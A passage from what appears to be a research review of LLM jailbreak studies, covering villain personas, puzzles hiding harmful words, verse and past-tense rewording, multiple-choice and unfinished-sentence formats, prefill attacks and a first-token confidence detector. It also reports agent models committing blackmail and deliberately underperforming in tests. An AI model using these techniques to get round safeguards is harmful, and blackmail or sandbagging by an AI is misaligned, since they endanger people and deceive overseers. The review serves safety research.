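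In every model, the largest increase between neighbouring levels is from flawed but good characters to egoists. For Qwen3-32b, the rate rises by 56.7 points at this step and by only 2.3 from egoists to villains. Qin and colleagues describe this as an abrupt decline in safety, but the levels are categories and need not be evenly spaced. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign the levels for their benchmark in *Too Good to be Bad*. In its test set, mentions of positive character traits drop from 521 for flawed but good characters to 81 for egoists, while mentions of negative traits rise from 89 to 514. This sharp change in the characters may explain much of the jump.

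The characters also received different tasks, so Qin and colleagues checked whether the villains had easier ones. This is unlikely, because Qwen3-32b without a persona complied with 60% of the tasks in each set. They then swapped the tasks. Paragons complied with 27% of their own tasks and 18% of the villains', while villains complied with 59% of either set, so the gap between good and bad characters remained. But 59% is close to the 60% rate without a persona and far below the villains' 86–90% in the main experiment. This difference leaves the size of the villain effect in doubt, and Qin and colleagues advise against combining the two sets of figures.

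### Reasoning traces and moral disengagement

Four of the eight models wrote visible reasoning traces, and a language model judged whether each trace flagged the request as harmful, illegal or against policy. In the villain cases with rewritten scenes, 66.0% of Qwen3-32b's traces flagged the request, and the model complied in 86.0% of cases. If both percentages cover the same cases, Qwen3-32b flagged the request and then complied in at least 52% of them. The corresponding minimum for DeepSeek-v3.2 is 47%. About a third of the two models' traces didn't flag the request, so some of the failures may have occurred because the model didn't recognize the harm.

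Qin and colleagues interpret this through the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people do harm without condemning themselves, for example by appealing to a higher purpose, blaming the victim or playing down the consequences. The researchers use the theory to classify patterns in the text and don't claim that models have such psychological states. They found one of the theory's eight mechanisms, "moral justification", in 92.0% of Qwen3-32b's villain traces and none of the others in more than 6.0%.

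The judge's definition of moral justification weakens this interpretation. In Bandura's theory, the term means presenting harm as serving a higher moral purpose. The judge instead recorded it whenever the model argued that it had to comply to stay faithful to the persona's character, traits or goals. A model prompted to play a character meets that definition if it reasons "this character would do it", even without any moral argument. The 92.0% is therefore just as consistent with plain instruction-following or with the character explanation. The rarity of the other mechanisms is also hard to interpret, because the judge's published instructions cover only three of the eight.

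Qin and colleagues' main reply to the simpler reading is that their trace labels predict the outcome better (AUROC 0.842) than a yes-or-no label for whether the model kept to its persona (0.724). But a yes-or-no label can only sort cases into two groups, so a more detailed measure has an advantage whatever its theoretical basis. In 93.5% of cases, a judge who saw only the trace could also predict whether the model would comply. Traces clearly contain information about the coming answer, but this doesn't establish that the written justification causes that answer.

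Compliance jumps from flawed but good characters to egoists. This also fits the simpler reading, in which the model merely predicts what the character would do, because egoists are willing to break rules for their own benefit. In Bandura's theory, people need justifications for acts that their own standards forbid. A villain has few such standards, so one might expect justification to matter most for the flawed but good character, who has many. A defender of the moral reading could answer that the standards belong to the trained assistant and that the villain role serves as the excuse. Keeping the persona fixed and varying only the excuse would test this.

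Two results come closer to such a test. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) added rationalisations to prompts and found that models then distorted information and deliberately underperformed more often. Excuses can therefore influence behaviour, but these tests didn't measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and a rationalisation also gives the model a new reason to act. In a small supplementary test, Qin and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to recognise and refute moral justifications in its own reasoning, and attack success fell from 44.3% to 35.5%. The general reminder to be safe could have caused even this modest reduction.

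The effect does not require reasoning traces either. Llama-3.1-70b writes none, but its attack success rate is still 40.7 points higher for egoists than for flawed but good characters.

### Poor villains that still give harmful help

If a villain persona makes a model more harmful, one might expect models to play villains well. Yi and colleagues found the opposite. They asked leading models to portray 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each moral level, and had language models mark every departure from the character's traits with a severity from 1 to 5. The fidelity score is

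S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ the worst single one and T the number of turns the character speaks. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop is again between the two middle levels, but both studies use the same classification of characters, so this isn't independent evidence for a boundary there. The drop of 0.43 is also smaller than it may sound. One additional departure of the lowest severity costs at least 0.5 points.

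In a typical failure described in the longer version of the study (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning turned on played a scene between two scheming rulers with insults and physical threats instead of manipulation. Models playing villains lost the most points on hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. That is plausible, since Claude models ranked much lower at playing villains than at general chat, but Yi and colleagues did not compare versions of the same model with and without safety training. Turning on reasoning made almost no difference: villain scores were 2.57 with it and 2.59 without.

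These findings are compatible with the high attack success rates of villain personas, because fidelity and harmful compliance are separate properties of an answer. A model can give usable instructions for a crime in the voice of an unconvincing villain, or portray a subtle manipulator without giving any information that would help a reader do harm. The character explanation predicts that compliance and the character's other traits will appear together, but in these studies they seem not to. However, the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so a direct test would have to score both properties in the same answers.

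Qin and colleagues did score both, but their fidelity figures are hard to use. No model averaged above 0.39 out of 1 across the four moral levels with rewritten scenes, which suggests that the models rarely stayed in character. But in the paper's later test of a defence, the untrained Qwen3-8b scored 0.95 on cases from the same benchmark, supposedly by the same criteria, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

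### Roles that make models safer

Paragon personas comply less, which suggests that developers could assign a role as a safety measure. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (Ziheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tried this with roles such as mother and school principal. The system message contained little more than the name of the role. The model wrote an answer, and other copies of it, also in these roles, acted as critics. They accepted the answer or sent it back with comments until every critic accepted or the process reached a fixed limit.

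With DeepSeek-V3, the share of unsafe outputs on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. The team found the critics' feedback crucial, and most of the improvement came in the first round. The drop came from the whole procedure, so it can't be compared directly with the fall from 58% to 40% that Qin and colleagues measured with a paragon persona alone. The team chose its roles by testing candidates on a safety benchmark and keeping the best, so the chosen roles may perform worse on new prompts.

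In a test where a model acting as an agent had an opportunity to commit blackmail, assigning a role alone, without critics, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 8%. Concrete roles such as "mother" worked better than abstract ones such as "parent".

Ziheng and colleagues attribute the effect to the fact that a role provides both values and a way of interpreting situations, which a list of rules lacks. Their proof that roles are superior to lists of principles assumes an ideal role that already leads to the right values and the right interpretation in every case. A simpler possibility is that a protective role makes the model more cautious about everything, which would also reduce unsafe outputs. A matched set of harmless requests is needed to distinguish this general caution from better judgment.

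### Limits of authored wrappers and model judges

The component experiment's narrow statistical intervals can make its results seem more general than they are. Chowdhury and colleagues report a 95% interval of 36.8 to 40.1 for the scenario's 38.4-point gain. They calculated it by resampling the requests while keeping the same four wrappers and four models. The interval therefore covers uncertainty from the choice of requests, but not uncertainty about how another team's wrappers would perform. That second uncertainty could be much larger, because the experiment used only four wrappers, all on security themes.

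The eight combinations also do not show which property of a part causes its effect. Adding a persona, for example, also makes the prompt longer and adds professional vocabulary. None of the combinations replaces a part with neutral text of the same length, which would help separate these influences. Real users of role-play systems also often build up a character over many messages, which the single-turn cases of Qin and colleagues do not cover.

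Judging is another source of error. The judge in the component experiment saw the original request and the answer but not the wrapper, and no independent group of people checked a representative sample of its labels. When matched benign AdvBench requests were given the scenario and instructions of the simulated-attack wrapper, the judge labelled 31.4% of Llama's answers as harmful and only 14.3% as useful. Chowdhury and colleagues cannot tell whether the wrapper drew out harmful material that the requests hadn't asked for or the judge mistook defensive security writing for attack instructions. Either way, some of the harm counted for the harmful requests may come from the wrapper's theme rather than the request.

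Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured how far judges can differ on the same material. He compared them with human majority votes on 596 answers, using two quantities. Precision is the share of answers labelled harmful that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge finds. The reported attack success rate is then

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision.

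A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. If half the answers were harmful, it would label about 58% of all answers harmful. Three general chat models used as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall between 0.06 and 0.65. Assuming a precision of 0.9, they would label between about 3% and 36% of the same answers harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found that attacks, unfamiliar models and certain topics could reduce their accuracy to near chance. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the test concentrated on difficult cases and doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use. The paper also found that methods that try many variants of a prompt get inflated success rates, because each attempt gives the judge another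 chance to make a mistake.

A comparison can still be valid despite such errors. If a judge misses the same share of harmful answers with and without a persona, the measured difference will be too small but have the right sign. The errors are a bigger problem when the wrapper changes the style of the answer. For example, closing instructions to write a structured security report could lead a judge to rate an answer as more harmful even if it contains no more usable detail, which would exaggerate the effect of those instructions.

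Qin and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly. On 200 answers, its compliance labels agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and a second judge model gave nearly the same average success rate on 400 cases. However, two of the paper's own authors supplied the human labels. The judge also checks only whether an answer complies with the harmful request, so an enthusiastic but useless reply from a model playing a villain could count as a success.

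## Controlled experiments on task and format framing

Much ordinary work with language models involves harmful text. A lawyer may need a threatening letter translated, and a moderation team needs hateful posts sorted from harmless ones. Developers therefore can't train a model to refuse every task that contains dangerous content. The model has to judge whether its output would add to the harm, which depends on the task. A classification returns only a label, and a translation or summary mostly repeats what the user already has, but completing a document or turning a description into code can produce new instructions, even though the job looks just as routine.

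Task framing can weaken refusal in three ways. It can make a readable request look like routine work, hide part of the request so that the model has to reconstruct it, or require an output with no natural place for a refusal. One prompt can do all three, which makes their effects hard to separate in experiments.

An early comparison by Rao and colleagues used 3,700 prompts in applications for translation, summarisation, classification and code generation. Each application was meant to perform its task, and the attacks tried to make the model do something else. The comparison therefore provides little evidence on whether such tasks weaken refusal of harmful requests.

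### Puzzles that contain the request

*The TIP of the Iceberg* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) introduces a benchmark of "task-in-prompt" attacks. Each prompt replaces a key word in a harmful request with a puzzle, such as a cipher, a riddle or a short program, and leaves the rest in plain language. The benchmark combines ten kinds of puzzle, four harmful aims and three difficulty levels. The hard level gives no hints, the medium level explains how to solve the puzzle, and the easy level also gives the solution.

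When asked directly, all six models refused each of the four requests in all 100 attempts. With the most effective puzzle for each aim, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 67–94% of the time. But these are the best results from 60 combinations of puzzle, difficulty and phrasing, and the averages are much lower. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over the ten puzzles for one aim, instructions for counterfeiting money.

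| Model | Hard | Medium | Easy (solution given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.3 | 37.3 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.0 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.6 | 45.7 | 51.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.2 | 22.4 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.4 | 44.4 | 88.3 |

The easy level helps separate the first two effects. The harmful word appears there in plain text, so the surrounding task was enough to make Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3.5-mini answer most of these prompts after refusing every direct request. GPT-4o complied about twice as often when the solution was missing, which suggests that hiding the word also mattered. The two smaller models complied less often when it was missing, probably because they often failed to solve the harder puzzles.

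These figures exclude prompts that attribute the answer to a third person, such as an experienced criminal. That phrasing lowered GPT-4o's rate for the same aim to 8.8% at the hard level and zero at the easy level. Berezin and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained the model against similar attacks. They left a control for future work that would replace the encoded word with a random string to show how often a model guesses the missing word from the rest of the request.

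*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested reconstruction without ciphers in two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Neither version gave an unsafe answer when the text stated the harmful aim directly. When they had to work out the aim by combining fragments, 18% of one version's answers and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

### Success rates by technique

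The student attacks that Giarrusso and colleagues collected allow a broader comparison of techniques, although the labels overlap and the attacks all targeted one small model.

| Family of techniques | Conversations | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made triggers from automated attacks | 51 | 23.5 |
| False premises, bad examples or gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2 |
| Personas and fictional or innocent settings | 696 | 15.1 |
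| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4 |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 13.1 |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9 |
| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 11.0 |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4 |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4 |

Three of these families include task framing. Cognitive overload includes mathematical problems and code generation, as well as distracting instructions and very long prompts. Conflicting goals include requests to summarise or complete harmful text, and encoding includes instructions hidden in data fields. The encoding rate is based on 13 successes and the rate for no technique on 7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A small model may also fail to interpret an encoded request.

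Success rates for the same wrapper vary widely between models. In the students' conversations, DAN succeeded 7 times out of 22. Berezin and colleagues separately measured its success rate at 3% on GPT-4o and 97% on Llama 3.1. In *Objective Matters* (2026), Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues tested five older wrappers, including translation into Zulu and an encyclopaedia format, on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Average success was only 6.8–12.4%, depending on the training method and data.

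### Verse, tone and plain rewording

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 1,200 harmful prompts into verse, then gave both versions to 25 models. The average attack success rate was 8.08% for the original prompts and 43.07% for the verse. Twenty handwritten poems, which had no prose counterparts, reached 62%. They attribute the effect to style alone, but the poems differed from the prose prompts in other ways.

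Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, examined these differences in one model, Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off. The jailbreak success rate rose from 10.44% in prose to 46.92% in verse. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. The model that rewrote the prompts as poems was also instructed to disguise the request and to make each poem ask for practical guidance, which some of the original prompts did not ask for.

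The team then removed poetic devices from poems and added them to prose, using 30 pairs of prompts. On average, a device changed the safety outcome in about 16% of cases. Adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute this to the milder synonyms that the rhymes required. Exchanging explicit harmful words between poems and prose consistently changed the outcomes, while substituting fairly neutral words did not. In this small test, vocabulary mattered more than rhyme, so part of the verse effect seems to come from concealing the request.

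The model's attention patterns, which show how strongly each new token draws on earlier ones, also differed between verse and prose. A classifier trained on these patterns separated the two forms with 98.5% accuracy, but within either form it separated safe from unsafe answers only about 66% of the time. A failure to detect verse therefore doesn't explain the unsafe answers.

*Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) kept the request in prose and changed its tone. The study rewrote 512 harmful prompts in eleven tones and tested 16 models. On the HarmBench requests, the average success rate was 10.4% for the originals and 36.1% for the versions GPT-4.1 rewrote. Curious, fearful and compassionate tones worked best.

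The difference between 10.4% and 36.1% probably overstates the effect of tone. The HarmBench rates Panda and Rai report for each tone range from 2.3% to 13.8%, and eight of the eleven are below the average for the original requests. The 36.1% is probably higher because it counts a request as successful if any of the eleven tones worked, which gives each request eleven attempts instead of one. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the prompts again in a neutral tone, the average fell to 11.0%, close to the original figure. So rewriting alone doesn't seem to raise the rate, although GPT-4.1 may have softened the requests along with the tone.

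Berezin and colleagues compared their attacks with an earlier, simpler method that rewords the harmful request in the past tense. In that comparison, the rewording worked almost as well as a puzzle. The table gives success rates in percent on JailbreakBench, another standard collection of harmful requests.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
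| Past tense | 82 | 51 | 84 | 72 |
| Programming puzzle | 86 | 74 | 91 | 87 |

The past-tense version gives the model no puzzle to solve and leaves the alarming words in place. A keyword filter caught every past-tense prompt and none of the puzzles. The high success rates therefore show that a request can avoid refusal without a task or hidden words. These rates don't apply to single attempts, because a successful attack on GPT-4o took 3.6 to 3.7 queries on average with either method.

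None of these studies compares framing with a plain rewording of equal length, so it remains unclear whether framing works better. The puzzle prompt outperforms the past-tense prompt by only four percentage points on GPT-4o, but by 7 to 23 points on the Llama models. A better test would match the prompts for length and vocabulary and vary only whether they set a task.

### Formats with no place for a refusal

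A multiple-choice question asks the model to compare options, which may not include refusing. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options, and tested 14 models. They changed the prompt in steps from an open question to a demand that the model choose an option and explain it. The share of English answers that gave concrete harmful help rose from 5.0% to 51.7% on average.

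The share fell to 44.1% when the prompt also asked for a full procedure and a better method. For some models, an explicit request for instructions may make the harm easier to recognise again.

The answer options had a large effect. On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's ordinary attack success rate was 1.0% for open questions and 31.0% for multiple-choice questions that asked for an explanation. Removing the options but keeping the request to answer and explain lowered the rate to 8.7%. Removing only the request for an explanation barely changed it, at 30.0%.

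In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the harmful question but replaced the options with harmless ones. The rate of concrete harmful help across four models fell from 26.7–71.0% to 0–2.0%, so the multiple-choice format alone doesn't cause the harm. But harmless options also give the model a safe way to complete the task, so this result is compatible with the idea that the lack of a safe option matters.

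Adding an option to refuse tests that idea more directly. The table gives attack success rates on the English questions, in percent.

| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 64.7 |

For most of these models, the results fit the explanation that the format had left no place for a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, choosing the refusal option in only 2.0% of cases. The option may also remind models to refuse. A safety instruction in the system message, with no extra option, lowered GPT-4o's rate to the same 1.3%. Testing an option that doesn't mention refusal, such as "none of these", would help separate the two explanations.

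In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 210 refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions and 210 answers to harmless ones. The attack's success rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65.0% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 harmless ones. An earlier version trained only on the refusals had rejected harmless questions too. Mismatched generalisation predicts that refusals would recover after training on this format.

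A data schema can create a similar conflict when it requires a field that the model can't fill honestly. *PhantomFill* (2026) tested this situation and found that two Claude models, Haiku and Opus, mostly avoided inventing a value by breaking the format. They wrote prose instead of the required JSON in 40 of 40 and 39 of 53 trials, respectively. Only one tested combination, a leading model with a schema that allowed an alternative to inventing a value, avoided both invention and format errors.

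A strict output format doesn't always make models less safe. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take customers' orders, comparing a prompt that asks for JSON with a supplied schema. The schema didn't increase unsafe acceptances in any of four models, and it reduced them from 13.3% to 8.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. Neither of these papers tested requests for harmful content, so they show how formats constrain answers but not how often a schema causes a jailbreak.

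### Unfinished sentences

An unfinished sentence also makes a refusal awkward, because "I cannot help" doesn't complete it grammatically. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) compared 210 complete harmful questions with versions that ended partway through a sentence. Across several open models, the average success rate rose from 26.4% to 38.4%, where a success was any answer with a harm rating above zero on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the rates were 13.8% and 25.0%, so the gap was about the same.

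Refusals tended to appear only after the model had finished the sentence, by which time it had often written something harmful. In two small models, moderately amplifying neurons associated with sentence endings led to more immediate refusals, but stronger amplification produced unrelated text. Unfinished openings that led into a method or a numbered procedure were among the most effective, while hypothetical or self-correcting ones produced less harm than complete questions.

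The main comparison appears to have used raw text without a chat template, which favours continuation. With the template, Llama-3.1-8B's rates were almost equal, at 16.7% for complete questions and 18.2% for unfinished ones. This fits the idea that assistant-start tokens give the model a natural place to begin a refusal. But Qwen3-4B's gap was larger with the template (42.4% against 65.5%) than without it (24.3% against 32.6%).

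Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse three kinds of unfinished prompt. The training clearly helped with only one of the three, and most kinds left out of the training data became more effective as jailbreaks. Unlike the multiple-choice pilot, this result suggests that a model can learn particular phrases without learning to recognise the harmful request behind them.

### Results on newer models

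The verse experiment tested several leading models from 2025, and the results differed sharply by provider. Verse raised the average attack success rate from 9.90% to 72.04% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.86% to 65.76% for Google's, but only from 1.76% to 8.71% for OpenAI's and from 2.11% to 5.24% for Anthropic's. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 2.27% to 0.60%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may resist verse because they don't understand what the poem asks for. This can't fully explain the results, because the rate was only 5.45% for the larger Claude Opus 4.1.

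Multiple-choice questions still worked on some newer models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded 34.7% of the time in English and 43.3% in Chinese, using the most effective format for each language. The success rate for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 stayed below 6% in both languages.

That resistance did not carry over to questions written by other models. On Chinese questions generated by GPT-5, the highest success rate was 99.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 82.7% for GPT-5 itself. Chen and colleagues caution that the generated questions may be subtler or closer to the boundary of what counts as harmful, so the high rates could partly reflect milder requests. Testing the same questions in open form would help show how much the format contributes.

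## Measurements of the probabilities of the first tokens

The experiments described so far evaluated finished answers, which contain only the tokens that the software picked. Before each pick, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a wrapper lowers the total probability of refusal openings from 99% to 70%. Software that always picks the most likely token may produce the same refusal in both cases, but at 70% a user who samples several answers will probably get one that doesn't open with a refusal. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from an open model, and some commercial interfaces report some of them.

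### KL divergence by token position

To find out where in an answer training changed a model, researchers compare its probabilities with those of another version at each position. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P and Q are two models' distributions over the next token, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as P gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under Q.

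For position k, the researcher gives the chat model and the base model the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of an answer, then computes the divergence between their predictions for token k. Averaging over many requests and answers gives one value per position. Suppose that at the first position the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.96 and the base model gives it 0.10. With all other tokens grouped together, the divergence is 0.96 ln(0.96/0.10) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.90), or about 2.05. If at a later position the chat model gives a token a probability of 0.60 and the base model gives it 0.50, the same calculation gives only about 0.02.

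Qi and colleagues measured how far the token probabilities of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B diverged from those of their chat versions. They took the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers for the models to read. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens of these answers than at later ones. It was low at the later tokens, so chat training had barely changed how the models continue a harmful answer once they have started it.

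When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the probabilities of the first tokens changed more than those of later tokens. The model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps.

A falling curve has other possible causes, because KL divergence counts every change in the probabilities, including changes in tone and layout, and a chat model differs from its base model in much more than safety. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, made a closer comparison between Llama-2-7B-Chat and a copy they had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. Over 500 samples, the divergence again fell at later token positions, even when an adversarial prompt surrounded the request. The two models shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens, and this overlap grew as the answer went on.

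The larger Llama-2-13B-Chat diverged more from the unsafe model, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as stronger resistance. But the unsafe model had only 7 billion parameters, so the difference in size may explain part of the extra divergence.

Some tokens may also have a high divergence wherever they appear. To separate this effect from that of position, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) computes the divergence expected for each kind of token given the positions where it occurs, and subtracts this from the observed average. It also averages D(P ‖ Q) and D(Q ‖ P), because the two can differ.

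### Fixing the first tokens

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed but not whether the change affects safety. Researchers can test that directly by fixing the opening of the answer and letting the model continue.

In 2024, refusals usually began with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time and that Gemma's chat version opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. As described earlier, starting the base Llama-2-7B's answers with a refusal prefix made fewer of them harmful. The share fell from 68.6% to 14.4% with "I apologize" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". An apology alone makes refusal less certain because the model can still go on to help.

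They also prefilled the opening tokens of a harmful answer and had Llama-2-7B-Chat continue from there. The attack success rate, near zero without prefilling, rose as follows.

| Harmful tokens fixed in advance | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 |
| 10 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 56.1 |
| 40 | 57.0 |

Five tokens had about three quarters of the effect of forty. These rates are rough estimates of u₂, the chance of an unsafe answer after an opening that isn't a refusal, and are well below the 0.9 used earlier for illustration. Even after forty harmful tokens, the model gave no harmful answer in 43% of cases, so it had some weak protection beyond the opening. Training the model to recover from such openings, a defence discussed later, lowers the rates much further.

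An attacker can also get a harmful opening by sampling repeatedly. If each sample has a 2% chance of opening without a refusal, the chance that at least one of 50 samples does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Qi and colleagues tested an attack that varies the sampling settings but not the request, and it succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests.

### Results on later models

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* found a similar decline with position in the Llama 3 family. It also counted the tokens that the base model rated as more likely than the aligned model did. There were more of these after harmful openings than in harmless contexts, and they included ordinary words related to style and structure. However, it compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some differences may come from using different releases.

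*SafeCOMM* (2025) compared three models fine-tuned on telecommunications data with their unaligned base models. The divergence was again high at the first few tokens and then fell quickly. The paper warns that such models may begin with a refusal, such as "I cannot, but ...", and still go on to give an unsafe answer.

Two methods that train models to write an assessment of a request produced different curves. In *ShallowDefend*, the divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Both versions differed sharply from the base model at the first token, simply because they began with an assessment and the base model began with an answer. A large divergence at the first token can therefore reflect a new format.

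*SAVeR²* (2026) reports a divergence that stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety data but low on general data, and takes this as evidence of deep alignment. The result shows that training changed the token probabilities at later positions, but a new style of reasoning about safety could raise the divergence there even if the answers became no safer. Prefilling tests are needed to distinguish deep alignment from a change in style.

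Prefilling tests don't require a base model for comparison, so they are easier to repeat on new models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open models, including members of the Llama 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.7 families. They used 179 clearly harmful requests and 23 kinds of prefilled opening, with five variants of each. An answer counted as a success only if two automated judges, which weren't given the prefilled text, both rated it as strong practical help.

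Among the large recent models, the most effective kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-Next. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was more resistant, but 75% of requests still succeeded with at least one opening. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. The GPT-OSS results come from a setup that left the reasoning trace empty.

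These results do not show that prefilling works better on these models than on Llama 2, because Struppek and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of the five variants worked, and they reported the best of the 23 kinds. If one attempt succeeds 42.1% of the time, as with five tokens on Llama-2-7B-Chat, five independent attempts would succeed about 93% of the time. Real attempts on the same request are not independent, but the calculation shows how much repetition alone can raise the figure.

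Even without prefilling, repeating a request raises the chance of getting at least one harmful answer. When Struppek and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 each plain request 115 times, it produced at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests.

### Detecting jailbreaks from the first token's confidence

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, used first-token probabilities to detect jailbreaks. They observed that models were often less certain how to begin answering a jailbreak prompt than an ordinary one. Their possible explanations are that refusal and compliance compete for the first token, and that jailbreak prompts differ from the text the model was trained on. The detector works in four steps:

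1. It puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." in front of the user's prompt.
2. The model reads the prompt as usual and gives each possible first token a raw score, called a logit.
3. The detector divides all the logits by a number τ, the temperature, and converts them to probabilities with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i.
4. It takes the largest probability as the model's confidence and flags the prompt if this is below a threshold.

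If the detector doesn't flag the prompt, the model continues its answer, so the check adds almost no time. In a timing test, inference took 394 seconds without the detector and 396 seconds with it. SmoothLLM, which runs the model on ten altered copies of each prompt, took 1,568 seconds.

Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly over the tokens. It never changes which token is most likely for a given prompt, but it can change which of two prompts gives more concentrated probabilities at the start of the answer. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens.

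| Prompt | Logits | Confidence at τ = 1 | Confidence at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 1 | 0.731 | 0.618 |
| B | 10, 8, 8 | 0.787 | 0.576 |

At τ = 1, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁹) for A and 1/(1 + 2e⁻²) for B. Doubling the temperature halves the gaps between logits, so the confidence becomes 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁵ + e⁻⁴·⁵) for A and 1/(1 + 2e⁻¹) for B. B's confidence falls more because two other tokens have logits fairly close to that of its top token, while A has only one such token.

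Suppose A is harmless and B is a jailbreak. At τ = 1, any threshold that flags B also flags A. At τ = 2, a threshold of 0.6 flags only B. Temperature can change which prompt has the higher confidence only if there are at least three tokens. With two, confidence at a given temperature depends only on the gap between their logits, so the prompt with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature.

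The differences in confidence can be tiny. For one pair of prompts on Llama-2-7B, confidence at τ = 1 was 0.9999807 for the jailbreak and 0.9999777 for the harmless prompt. At τ = 1.25 the order reversed, with 0.9998046 for the jailbreak and 0.9998197 for the harmless prompt. Gaps this small could be sensitive to rounding in the model's arithmetic.

### When confidence points the wrong way

The detector assumes that jailbreaks lower confidence, which is not true of every model. Without the added instruction, it scored an AUROC of 0.89 on Llama-2-7B against AutoDAN's optimised prompts, but only 0.17 on Vicuna-7B and 0.05 on Vicuna-13B. These scores already include a tuned temperature. Without temperature scaling, the AUROC for Vicuna-7B was 0.16.

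Scores so far below 0.5 mean that the two Vicuna models were usually more confident on the jailbreaks than on the harmless prompts. One likely reason is that a wrapper can prescribe how the answer begins, as the paper's AutoDAN example does, which makes the first token easy to predict. Reversing the rule would make the detector work on Vicuna but fail on Llama 2.

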